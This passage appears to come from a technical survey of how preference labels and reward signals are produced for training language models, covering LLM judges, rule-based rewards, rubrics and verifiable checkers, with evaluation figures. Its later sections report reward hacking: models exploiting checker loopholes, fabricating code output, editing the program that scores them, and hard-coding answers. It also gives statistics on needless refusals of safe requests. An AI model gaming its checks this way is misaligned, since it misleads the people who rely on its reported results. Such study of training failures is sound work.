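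Developers can set the weights by hand or fit them to examples. They can also give the grader the whole list and ask for a single score. Gunjal and colleagues got their best training results that way, but a single score doesn't show how the grader weighed the criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar objection to direct comparisons of two responses, which combine all the criteria into one answer and don't show which ones a response failed.

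Separate questions also create more chances for error. If an if-then rule depends on five answers, each right 93.6% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 72% of the time. A weighted sum is less sensitive to a single error, because one wrong answer shifts the score but may not change which response scores higher.

### The direct LLM judge

Asking an LLM judge which response is better takes much less preparation, so it is the natural baseline. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared such labels with human ones on three tasks: summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Both dialogue tasks used pairs from HH-RLHF. A Google PaLM 2 model read both responses and assigned probabilities to "1" and "2" as the label of the better one. The researchers asked twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and averaged the results.

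With the best prompt for each task, the judge matched people on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. The summary figure covers only pairs where the annotators were confident. The other two are not far below the ceiling of about 75% implied by how often people disagree on HH-RLHF. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched people on only 63% of summary pairs. On 56% of pairs, it picked the same position both before and after the researchers swapped the order of the responses.

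Lee and colleagues found that replacing a brief question with detailed rating instructions had little effect on agreement with human labels. Agreement rose by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness, and fell by 0.2 on helpfulness.

They then trained reward models and final models on both kinds of label. People compared the final models' summaries and helpful responses with those of the starting model, and rated each response on the third task as harmless or harmful.

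| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, judge labels | Final model, human labels | Final model, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | preferred 73% of the time | preferred 71% of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | preferred 64% of the time | preferred 63% of the time |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% harmless | 88% harmless |

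The judge's labels produced less accurate reward models than human labels did on every task, but the final models were about as good on two tasks and better on the third. For summaries, labels from the brief question produced a more accurate reward model than labels from the detailed question (77.9% against 74.2%), but a worse final model.

Newer judges agree with people somewhat more often. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them. On MT-Bench, excluding pairs that people called a tie, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. Agreement hardly depended on how capable the judge was, with GPT-4o, from 2024, reaching 83% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, reaching 85%. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which response is objectively correct, the same two models scored 67% and 96%. Models have become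 much better at recognising correct answers, but disagreement between people probably limits any judge's score on MT-Bench.

Norman and colleagues stress that kappa on MT-Bench was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain most of the gap between kappa and the 85% agreement rate, since 85% agreement on balanced two-way labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The kappa figures probably include the ties that the agreement figures leave out. The study also found, surprisingly, almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in response length. The length rule matches people on about 70% of MT-Bench pairs, so a judge that matches people on 85% must pick the longer response at least 55% of the time.

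### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards replace the broad question with narrow ones for safety. Mu and colleagues tested a policy with three types of request. The model should briefly refuse some, such as requests for malware, and decline others with care, such as requests for methods of self-harm. It should answer the rest, including safe requests that only sound dangerous. Twenty-one propositions describe the responses. For example, the ideal brief refusal contains an apology and a statement that the model can't help, but no judgemental language or further content.

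The total reward for response $c$ to prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Most of the features $\phi_i$ are the grader's probabilities that the propositions are true. The other five are probabilities of overall classes, such as "ideal", which the system computes from the propositions.

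To fit the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a model write four responses of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request to refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The weights minimise the average hinge loss over pairs in which $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

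The loss is zero if the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Otherwise, the loss is the amount by which the lead falls short of 1. If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the loss is 0.4. With at most 23 features, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of request are enough. Weights that the researchers set by hand generally made the trained model refuse more safe requests.

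#### How accurate the grader was

The researchers labelled every relevant proposition for 518 responses by hand. Graders of four increasing sizes, the largest comparable in size to GPT-4, had average accuracies of 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%. The 94% is probably too high, because the researchers improved the grader's prompts by studying its mistakes on the same 518 responses. They report a split of 351 responses for training and 167 for testing, but describe tuning the prompts and scoring the graders on the full set.

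Averages also don't show how rarely some propositions are true. The smallest grader scored 7.4% on whether a response contains disallowed content, and the next size up scored 92.5%. These figures add up to almost 100%, which suggests that one grader nearly always answered "yes" and the other "no". If so, answering "no" every time would score about 92%, not far below the largest grader's 96.9%. The largest grader's lowest score was 82.9%, on whether a response fully and accurately answers the request, which takes knowledge of the subject as well as careful reading.

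The system must also recognise the type of request before it can apply the right rules. People agreed with its classification for 85% of the requests it marked to be answered, 90% of those it marked for brief refusal, and 96% of those it marked for careful refusal.

#### The comparison with human safety labels

Members of the research team compared three models on 353 prompts without knowing which model had written which response.

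| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Which model is best depends on how one weighs unsafe responses against needless refusals. OpenAI used F1, here the harmonic mean of the first two columns, and by that measure even the model without safety training beats the one trained on human safety labels. The model trained with rules gave 2.7 points more unsafe responses than the human-labelled model and 12.3 points fewer needless refusals. The human-labelled model is better if a point of unsafe responses counts more than 4.5 times as much as a point of needless refusals. Many people would give unsafe responses that much weight when requests concern weapons or suicide.

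The result is also weak evidence that the human labels were wrong. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation, which the researchers traced to the choice of responses. Only a third of the data on safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model was trained on far more good refusals than bad ones. The researchers added bad refusals by hand and trained again to produce the model in the table. Rule-Based Rewards avoid this problem because they score whatever the model writes during training. A developer who uses the same rules to label a fixed set of pairs could still have the problem, even if the labels are accurate.

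The rules needed less human work. The researchers had labelled 518 responses for the grader. When they cut the human safety data to the same number, the resulting model did slightly worse on both measures than the models trained with rules or with the full human data. Different people had labelled the two sets, so this comparison is rough.

### Choosing rules for each pair

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, used rules to label preference pairs, so their labels can be compared with human ones on the same data. GPT-4 wrote 400 safety rules, and the researchers kept the 100 that overlapped least. Llama 3 70B scores each response from 0 to 1 on each rule. Most rules are irrelevant to any given pair, so the method uses only the five on which the two responses differ most, with a bonus for relevance to the prompt. The researchers trained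 a small model to predict these five, so they don't have to apply all 100 rules to every new pair. The response with the higher average score is labeled as preferred.

Li and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that choosing the largest differences makes the five votes as informative as possible about the true preference. In practice, a large difference can also come from a grading mistake, and picking the five largest out of 100 makes such mistakes more likely to be among the votes.

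They relabelled pairs from HH-RLHF, then trained some reward models on the new labels and others on the original human labels. They tested these models on the safety part of RewardBench, which has 490 pairs where the better response is a refusal and 250 where the better response answers a harmless request that contains alarming words. The last column below weights the two groups equally.

| Training pairs | Labels | Should refuse | Should answer | RewardBench safety score | Equal weight |
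|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Rules | 94.6 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| 1,000 | Human | 90.7 | 95.8 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| 2,000 | Rules | 95.0 | 90.4 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| 2,000 | Human | 91.1 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| 5,000 | Rules | 95.8 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| 5,000 | Human | 89.8 | 94.0 | 91.2 | 91.9 |

The rule labels score higher on the official measure at every size, but that measure includes almost twice as many pairs where refusing is right as pairs where answering is right. When the two kinds of pairs are weighted equally, the human labels are slightly ahead at 1,000 and 2,000 pairs and behind at 5,000. The models trained on rule labels were four to five points worse at preferring an answer over a refusal when the request was harmless. This is expected, since all 100 rules concern safety and none rewards a response for being useful.

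The human labels may also have been at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues drew their training pairs at random from all of HH-RLHF, including the part labelled for helpfulness, so some human labels probably measured something other than what the benchmark tests.

A second experiment compared ways of labelling the same 1,000 synthetic pairs. Direct labels from GPT-4 gave a safety score of 93.4, the average of all 100 rules gave 93.9, five random rules gave 93.3, and adaptively chosen rules gave 95.1. Splitting the question into rules made little difference here unless the rules were chosen adaptively. Compared with GPT-4's direct labels, the adaptive rules got about 16 more pairs right in a group of 136 questions that models shouldn't answer, and about seven fewer right among the 250 harmless requests.

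### A reproducible label can still be wrong

With a language model's scores, it is hard to find out why a particular label came out as it did. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, address this with a method called Symbolic Preference Labeling. Llama 3.3 70B only fills in a form. It picks one of ten topics for the request and answers five yes-or-no questions about the request and four about the response. Eight handwritten rules turn the answers into one of five verdicts, from best to worst:

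1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

If a request on a sensitive topic asks for a method or explicit steps, a refusal is justified and a substantive answer is harmful. If the request is framed as educational, historical or fictional and asks for neither, a refusal is unjustified and a substantive answer is helpful. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen response.

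Lyu and Rahmani used Z3, a logic solver, to prove that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same set of answers. The form allows 5,120 sets of answers, and no rule applies to 476 of them. Of 481 candidate pairs, 465 received a label. Anyone with the stored answers can recompute all 465 labels without calling the language model again.

None of this shows that the answers on the form are right. Six people answered the same questions about 200 requests, and Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's answers with the most common human answer to each question.

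| Question about the request | Correct, valid forms only | Correct, counting failed forms as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 79% | 75% |
| Educational framing | 78% | 75% |
| Historical framing | 97% | 93% |
| Fictional framing | 100% | 96% |
| Asks for a method | 94% | 90% |
| Asks for explicit steps | 76% | 73% |

The topic figure is partly an artefact, because people chose from four topics and the model from ten. The errors on explicit steps are more worrying because all 43 are in the same direction, with the model recording a request for steps where people didn't. Suppose a student asks, for a chemistry class, why nerve agents stop muscles from working. If the answers on the form are correct, a good explanation is preferred to a refusal. If the model wrongly records a request for steps, the explanation counts as harmful compliance and the refusal is preferred. The solver can't detect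 this mistake, and recomputing the label reproduces it.

The model also failed to fill in the form for eight requests, and wrote a refusal or a message of support instead. All eight were among the 22 requests that the dataset marked as harmful and about self-harm. The failure rate was therefore 36% in this group, where labels may matter most, compared with 4% overall. Reports on language-model graders should therefore break down coverage by topic. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used a grader trained only to be helpful, which may reduce this problem. They found it more precise at labelling disallowed content.

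#### How the labels compare with a direct judge's

Lyu and Rahmani also used the same Llama model as a direct judge, with the eight rules described in words. The two methods disagreed on 93 (21%) of the 443 pairs that both labelled. If each of these 93 pairs has a right answer, one of its two labels must be wrong, so at least one method made 47 or more errors. No person labelled the pairs, so nobody knows which method that was. The six raters saw only the requests, so nobody checked the four answers about each response either.

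The labels also depend on which model answers the questions about the requests. With GLM-4.5-Air, 46 of the 465 labels flipped and 10 disappeared. With Mistral Large, 40 flipped and 29 disappeared.

The form should cover each request only once, as an earlier version of the method shows. In that version, the model read the request with each response and answered all the questions at the same time. In 291 of the 481 pairs, it described the same request differently depending on the response. Switching to one shared description flipped 65 of the 465 labels.

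To see whether such differences matter in training, Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on the 443 pairs, five times for each set of labels. They then counted refusals on 1,319 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts.

| Labels | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Symbolic labels, shared description | 40.5% | 85.0% |
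| Symbolic labels, earlier version | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Direct judge labels | 45.6% | 84.8% |

The symbolic labels reduced needless refusals by 5.1 points compared with the judge's labels (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5), with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. The interval covers only variation between training runs, not the choice of pairs or test prompts. The result doesn't show that the symbolic labels were more accurate, because labels that favour answering more often would reduce refusals whether or not they were right. A text-pattern check on the first 400 characters identified the refusals, so the figures don't show whether the model's answers to toxic prompts were harmful.

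Direct judges, too, can be reproducible but wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated, but both had a strong position bias. With Qwen 3 8B, one position won about 69% of comparisons, although each response appeared equally often in both positions. The advantage of Lyu and Rahmani's stored answers is that someone who disputes a label can see whether the problem lies in the topic, another answer, a rule or the ranking of verdicts.

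### Rubrics and checklists

A safety policy applies the same rules to many prompts, while a rubric or checklist lists criteria for a single prompt. Prompt-specific criteria extend the method to open-ended requests, such as those for medical advice. Researchers have mostly compared the language model's judgments with human judgments one criterion at a time.

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people each labelled 30 responses for rule violations. The LLM judge agreed with them on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). Both figures compare one rater with another, which avoids the mismatch He and colleagues found in comparisons with pooled labels. But the sample is too small to show whether the judge or a person is more reliable.

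According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), the developers of HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, checked GPT-4.1's grading on 60,896 examples. In five of seven themes, the model agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did. Smaller projects can copy the design of *PanCanBench* (2026), a pancreatic cancer benchmark. Two oncology fellows and GPT-5 graded the same 424 criteria, and the researchers compared GPT-5's average kappa with the fellows to the kappa between the two fellows.

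If one grader agrees well with human labels, a cheaper one may not. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, compared two graders with a doctor's labels for 200 criteria. GPT-4.1, used for evaluation, agreed with the doctor more than the 8-billion-parameter grader used in training did. Researchers therefore need to check the grader that produces the training signal.

#### From criteria to preferences

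A grader that judges single criteria accurately can still give unreliable preference labels when two responses are close. Suppose a rubric has ten equally important criteria, and the grader judges each one correctly 87% of the time, with independent errors. The table shows the results when one response truly meets one more criterion than the other, and when it meets three more.

| Criteria truly met | Right label | Tie | Wrong label |
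|---|---|---|---|
| 7 against 6 | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| 8 against 5 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

Dropping close pairs makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves easier comparisons for training. The rubric can also omit something that people care about, and a better grader wouldn't fix that.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a filter of this kind. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote checklists for 130,000 user instructions and scored each response on every item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores for each item. For items that code can verify, such as how often a letter appears, the researchers averaged the model's score with the result of a small program. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item, labelled them by the weighted average of the item scores, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them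 with DPO.

The same 72-billion-parameter model also judged responses directly, scoring each one 25 times without a checklist. On InFoBench, which tests whether a model meets detailed requirements, the trained model scored 84.1 with checklist labels and 76.1 with direct labels, compared with 78.1 before training. On IFEval, it averaged 78.6 with checklist labels and 75.2 with direct labels, compared with 77.3 before training. This is good evidence in favour of asking narrow questions, because the same model supplied both sets of judgements, though the programs may account for part of the gain.

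Both benchmarks test explicit instructions, which checklists capture best. On AlpacaEval, which uses more general requests, labels from the Skywork reward model worked much better than checklist labels. Specialised reward models also matched the preference labels in RewardBench more often than checklist scores did.

Models trained with the early checklists sometimes learned to write a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added one item to every checklist to check whether the response directly addresses the request in a suitable tone.

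Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make language-model judges agree more with people. For each of about 3,000 medical prompts, they paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a copy they had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and small judges improved the most. The test measures how well a judge notices deliberately added faults, which may be easier than predicting which of two ordinary responses people would choose.

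They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different kinds of reward and scored it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Direct score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

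Rubrics written by a language model worked about as well as those written by physicians, provided the model had a reference answer. Much of the gain came from the reference answer, which added 7.8 points when shown to the direct judge. Turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in the main experiments and also graded the trained models, so some of the improvement could come from the models learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

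*Open Rubric System* (2026) tested rubrics on whole preference pairs. Its system adapts the criteria to each pair before comparing the responses. On the Chinese part of PPE Preference, a benchmark of preferences between model responses, it picked the preferred response 82.3% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the best open reward model tested. On RewardBench 2, the scores were 90.7 and 84.1. The system used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, so its lead may come as much from the model's size as from the rubrics.

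## Labels from tests and exact checks

A program can check some requirements without a grader reading the response. It can compare a final answer with the known solution, run code on test inputs, or count the words in a summary. Such checks cost almost nothing and give the same result every time, and developers use them widely to train models in mathematics and coding. They still make errors, and reinforcement learning can amplify these errors because the model learns to produce whatever the checker accepts.

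### From pass or fail to a training signal

To match answers, a program extracts the final answer from the response (often from a box the prompt asks for), converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. Unit tests run the generated code on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A short function checks instructions that involve counting, such as a word limit.

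To make preference pairs, the developer checks several responses to each prompt and pairs one that passes with one that fails. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes checking six responses to each of 618,000 problems and dropping the problems where all six were right or all six were wrong. All the responses came from Qwen2.5-Math itself, so the label couldn't be guessed from differences in style between writers.

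That risk also arises when several models write the responses. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) used five models and up to five constraints per prompt. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model met every constraint in 26% of its responses, and Llama 3 8B did so in 6%. If chosen responses were drawn evenly from all that passed, and rejected ones from all that failed, the Qwen model would have written about a third of the chosen responses and under a fifth of the rejected ones. *Decomposing the Delta* also showed that checking responses doesn't guarantee better training than model-size labels.

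Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) skips the pairs and uses the results directly, usually as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses pass, each passing response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

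### False positives and false negatives

A checker can accept an incorrect response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects.

Suppose 30% of a model's responses are correct, and the checker accepts 86% of the correct ones and 2% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 responses:

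| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 258 | 14 | 272 |
| Fail | 42 | 686 | 728 |

A passing response is correct 94.9% of the time, and a failing one is incorrect 94.2% of the time. If the developer pairs passes with fails at random, the order is right in $0.949 \times 0.942 \approx 89\%$ of pairs and reversed in only $0.051 \times 0.058 \approx 0.3\%$. The other 10% are actually ties, since both responses are correct in 5.5% of pairs and both are incorrect in 4.9%.

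Random flips with the same accuracy would reverse the remaining 11% of pairs, so a checker's errors do much less direct damage. But its labels on the ties are systematic noise, with patterns a model can learn. If both responses are correct, the checker gives the higher rank to the one whose format it can read, and if both are incorrect, to the one that wrongly passes because of a gap in its rules.

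The 89% is also an average that few prompts will match. On a prompt that the model gets right only 2% of the time, the same checker accepts more incorrect responses than correct ones, so only 47% of the pairs are in the right order and the other 53% contain two incorrect responses. On a prompt that the model gets right 90% of the time, 44% are in the right order and 56% contain two correct responses.

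### Correct answers that fail the check

Rule-based checkers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on responses to problems from four datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. On 1,000 examples, GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with people (kappa 0.93). More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. They did worse on harder datasets, and on general science questions the share of correct answers they accepted fell below 60%.

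*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that a popular rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models independently judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared, followed by differences in formatting and in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, so it isn't a false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected. In the example above, 5.8% of rejected responses are correct, although the false negative rate is 14%.

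A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of software. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit that gave rewritten but mathematically identical answers to four configurations of common checkers. The configurations accepted between 54% and 95% of the answers.

A language model can recognise more of these equivalent answers, but it may also accept wrong ones. In one comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a model-based checker had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%. If 30% of responses were correct, 96% of the preference pairs built from the rule-based checker's labels would be in the right order, compared with 47% for the model-based checker.

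A compromise is to check responses with rules first and use a model to recheck only the ones the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker. The trained model averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with rules alone and 41.0 before training.

Xu and colleagues used the same design with their own small checker, TinyV, and raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 51.8 to 54.5. Nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark they built from hard-to-verify answers. The average on the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points, although a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 1.6 points on them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based checker matters most when the training answers are hard to verify by rule. A developer can probably do without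 one for plain numerical answers.

### Wrong code that passes

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and pass incorrect programs, because they cover only some of what a program should do. In SWE-bench, models try to fix reported problems in real software projects, and the developers' own tests check the fixes. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task from the Django web framework in which a complete fix has to change both the function escape() and how a second function, urlize(), processes links. The tests check only the output of escape(), so a patch that leaves links broken still passes.

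Such gaps are common. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated attacker found known-incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of the benchmark. Patches can also break something new. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4% of the certainly incorrect patches to faulty changes beyond those needed.

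Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but the new tests can be wrong too. When researchers extended the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, 15.3% of a base model's programs passed the original tests and failed the new ones. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. Tests written by language models to repair weak benchmarks did worse, and 61.9% of them were defective because they rejected the reference solution. *SWE-ABS* (2026) proposes a more careful method, which first adds tests for code that the patch affects, then generates plausible but wrong patches and adds tests that reject them. Any new test should also accept several different correct solutions, because otherwise it replaces false positives with false negatives.

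### Instructions that code can check

Constraint checks come closest to being error-free, which makes them a good test of what happens when a model trains on a narrow but accurate signal. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFBench, a benchmark with 58 constraints such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They also wrote 29 different constraints for training, each with a Python function to check it, and combined them with the 25 from the older benchmark IFEval. They then trained a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already been through DPO:

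| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The model became much better at following constraints, including types not seen in training. But it lost more than a third of its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares responses to general requests. The researchers noticed that models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the task. Such a model, asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, is more likely to avoid repetition at the expense of the recipe. Better checking functions wouldn't solve this, because the functions already measured what they were meant to. The researchers suggest adding a reward for general preference.

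### How much noise reinforcement learning tolerates

Studies from 2026 reach conclusions that sound incompatible. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the optimistic case. A correct response gets an average reward of one minus the false negative rate, and an incorrect one gets the false positive rate. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \text{false negative rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

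which is 0.84 in the example above. In their model, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker whenever $J$ is above zero, and errors only slow it down. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments on Python problems show the same change of direction at zero. Real training runs end, however, so a delay can still be a loss. With $J$ at 0.3, their model scored 14.6 to 16.0 instead of 20.8, and false positives did more harm than false negatives.

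In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and flipped the rewards for whole groups of responses. With 20% of groups flipped, the model stayed within one point of clean training, and with 30%, within about two points. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could exceed one point. Flipping the rewards for single responses did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though only two runs support that figure. Gupta and Joshi warn that other models may respond differently. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B still learned well with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

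Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that wrong labels harm this kind of training. They took a dataset whose reference answers were supposed to be wrong, found that at least 16% were correct, and removed those. A model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no higher than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. They also corrected 600 database queries written by people, 62% of which contained errors. Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

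The results are close at low error rates. Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, which is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results. The two studies differ more in the kind of error than in the amount. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a prompt came up, so the errors tended to cancel. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time, and in Zhu and Kang's data the model was already likely to make that mistake. Corrections designed for random flips didn't help with these errors.

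### Errors a model can exploit

A checker's error rate before training can be a poor predictor of how much it will harm training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into a correct checker. Rejecting correct answers in a common LaTeX format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format. Accepting nearly right answers stopped progress early, because by about step 50 almost every wrong answer passed and the model could gain little reward by improving.

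In two other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When it was "python", the model wrote code it couldn't run, made up the output, and ended at 0.6% accuracy. At the start of training, few responses contained the word, so an audit then would have found a very low false positive rate.

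Model-based checkers have faults like these even when nobody plants them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small checker on labelled examples, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. But after about 450 steps of training against this checker, the model began to give answers such as a single "{" or a string of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's estimate of the true accuracy fell steeply. A checker that gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning didn't have this problem.

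Fixed preference pairs limit the danger because the checker never scores what the trained model writes. But the model still learns any loophole that already appears in the chosen responses.

### Spurious Rewards and the replies to it

A model can improve even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coin toss as the reward, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding only incorrect answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from spurious rewards or got worse.

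The researchers argue that training brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code that it can't run, and it was right 60.9% of the time when it did so and 28.0% when it didn't. Spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. The researchers attribute this increase to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far one update can move a probability. They show that clipping can favour behaviour that is already likely.

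Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave reliable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation and traces them to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation and points to model strength, since a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

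Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found a case that none of these accounts fully explains. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, saved at different points in its original training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. On synthetic problems that neither could have memorised, the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never got past 9.5%. But the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

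The cause is still unknown, but either way, a gain on one Qwen model and an old benchmark is weak evidence that a checker's labels are good. A run with random rewards shows how much of the gain would have happened without informative labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) included such a run on MATH-500, where random rewards gained 0.65 points and the reward under test gained 4.65. Developers should also test on a second model family and on problems written after the model's training data was collected.

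### What the checks leave out

Answer matching lets some broken reasoning through, and it doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the explanation. Code can pass every test and still be insecure or impossible to maintain. None of the checks above tests for harmful content, and answer matching can discourage honesty. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess receives an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" receives nothing, so training favours the guess no matter how confidently the model words it.

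Models can also pass a check without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi describe models that had to work out a general rule from examples but instead listed the answer for each example on up to 74% of hard tasks. In another experiment, a model could edit the program that scored it. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

Several signs can reveal that a model is learning the checker and not the task:

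- Pass rates rise while human ratings stay flat or fall. The drop on AlpacaEval after constraint training is a cheaper version of this warning, with an LLM judge in place of people.
- The training reward rises much faster than the score on tests the model hasn't trained on. With leaky MBPP tests, the reward rose by 8.4 points and the held-out score by 0.2.
- The reward jumps suddenly, as it did when the model discovered the "{" loophole.
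- Responses start to look alike. With one LLM judge as the checker, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".
- The model solves fewer problems than before when it gets many attempts at each, even though its first attempt succeeds more often. Zhu and Kang saw this after training on wrong reference answers.

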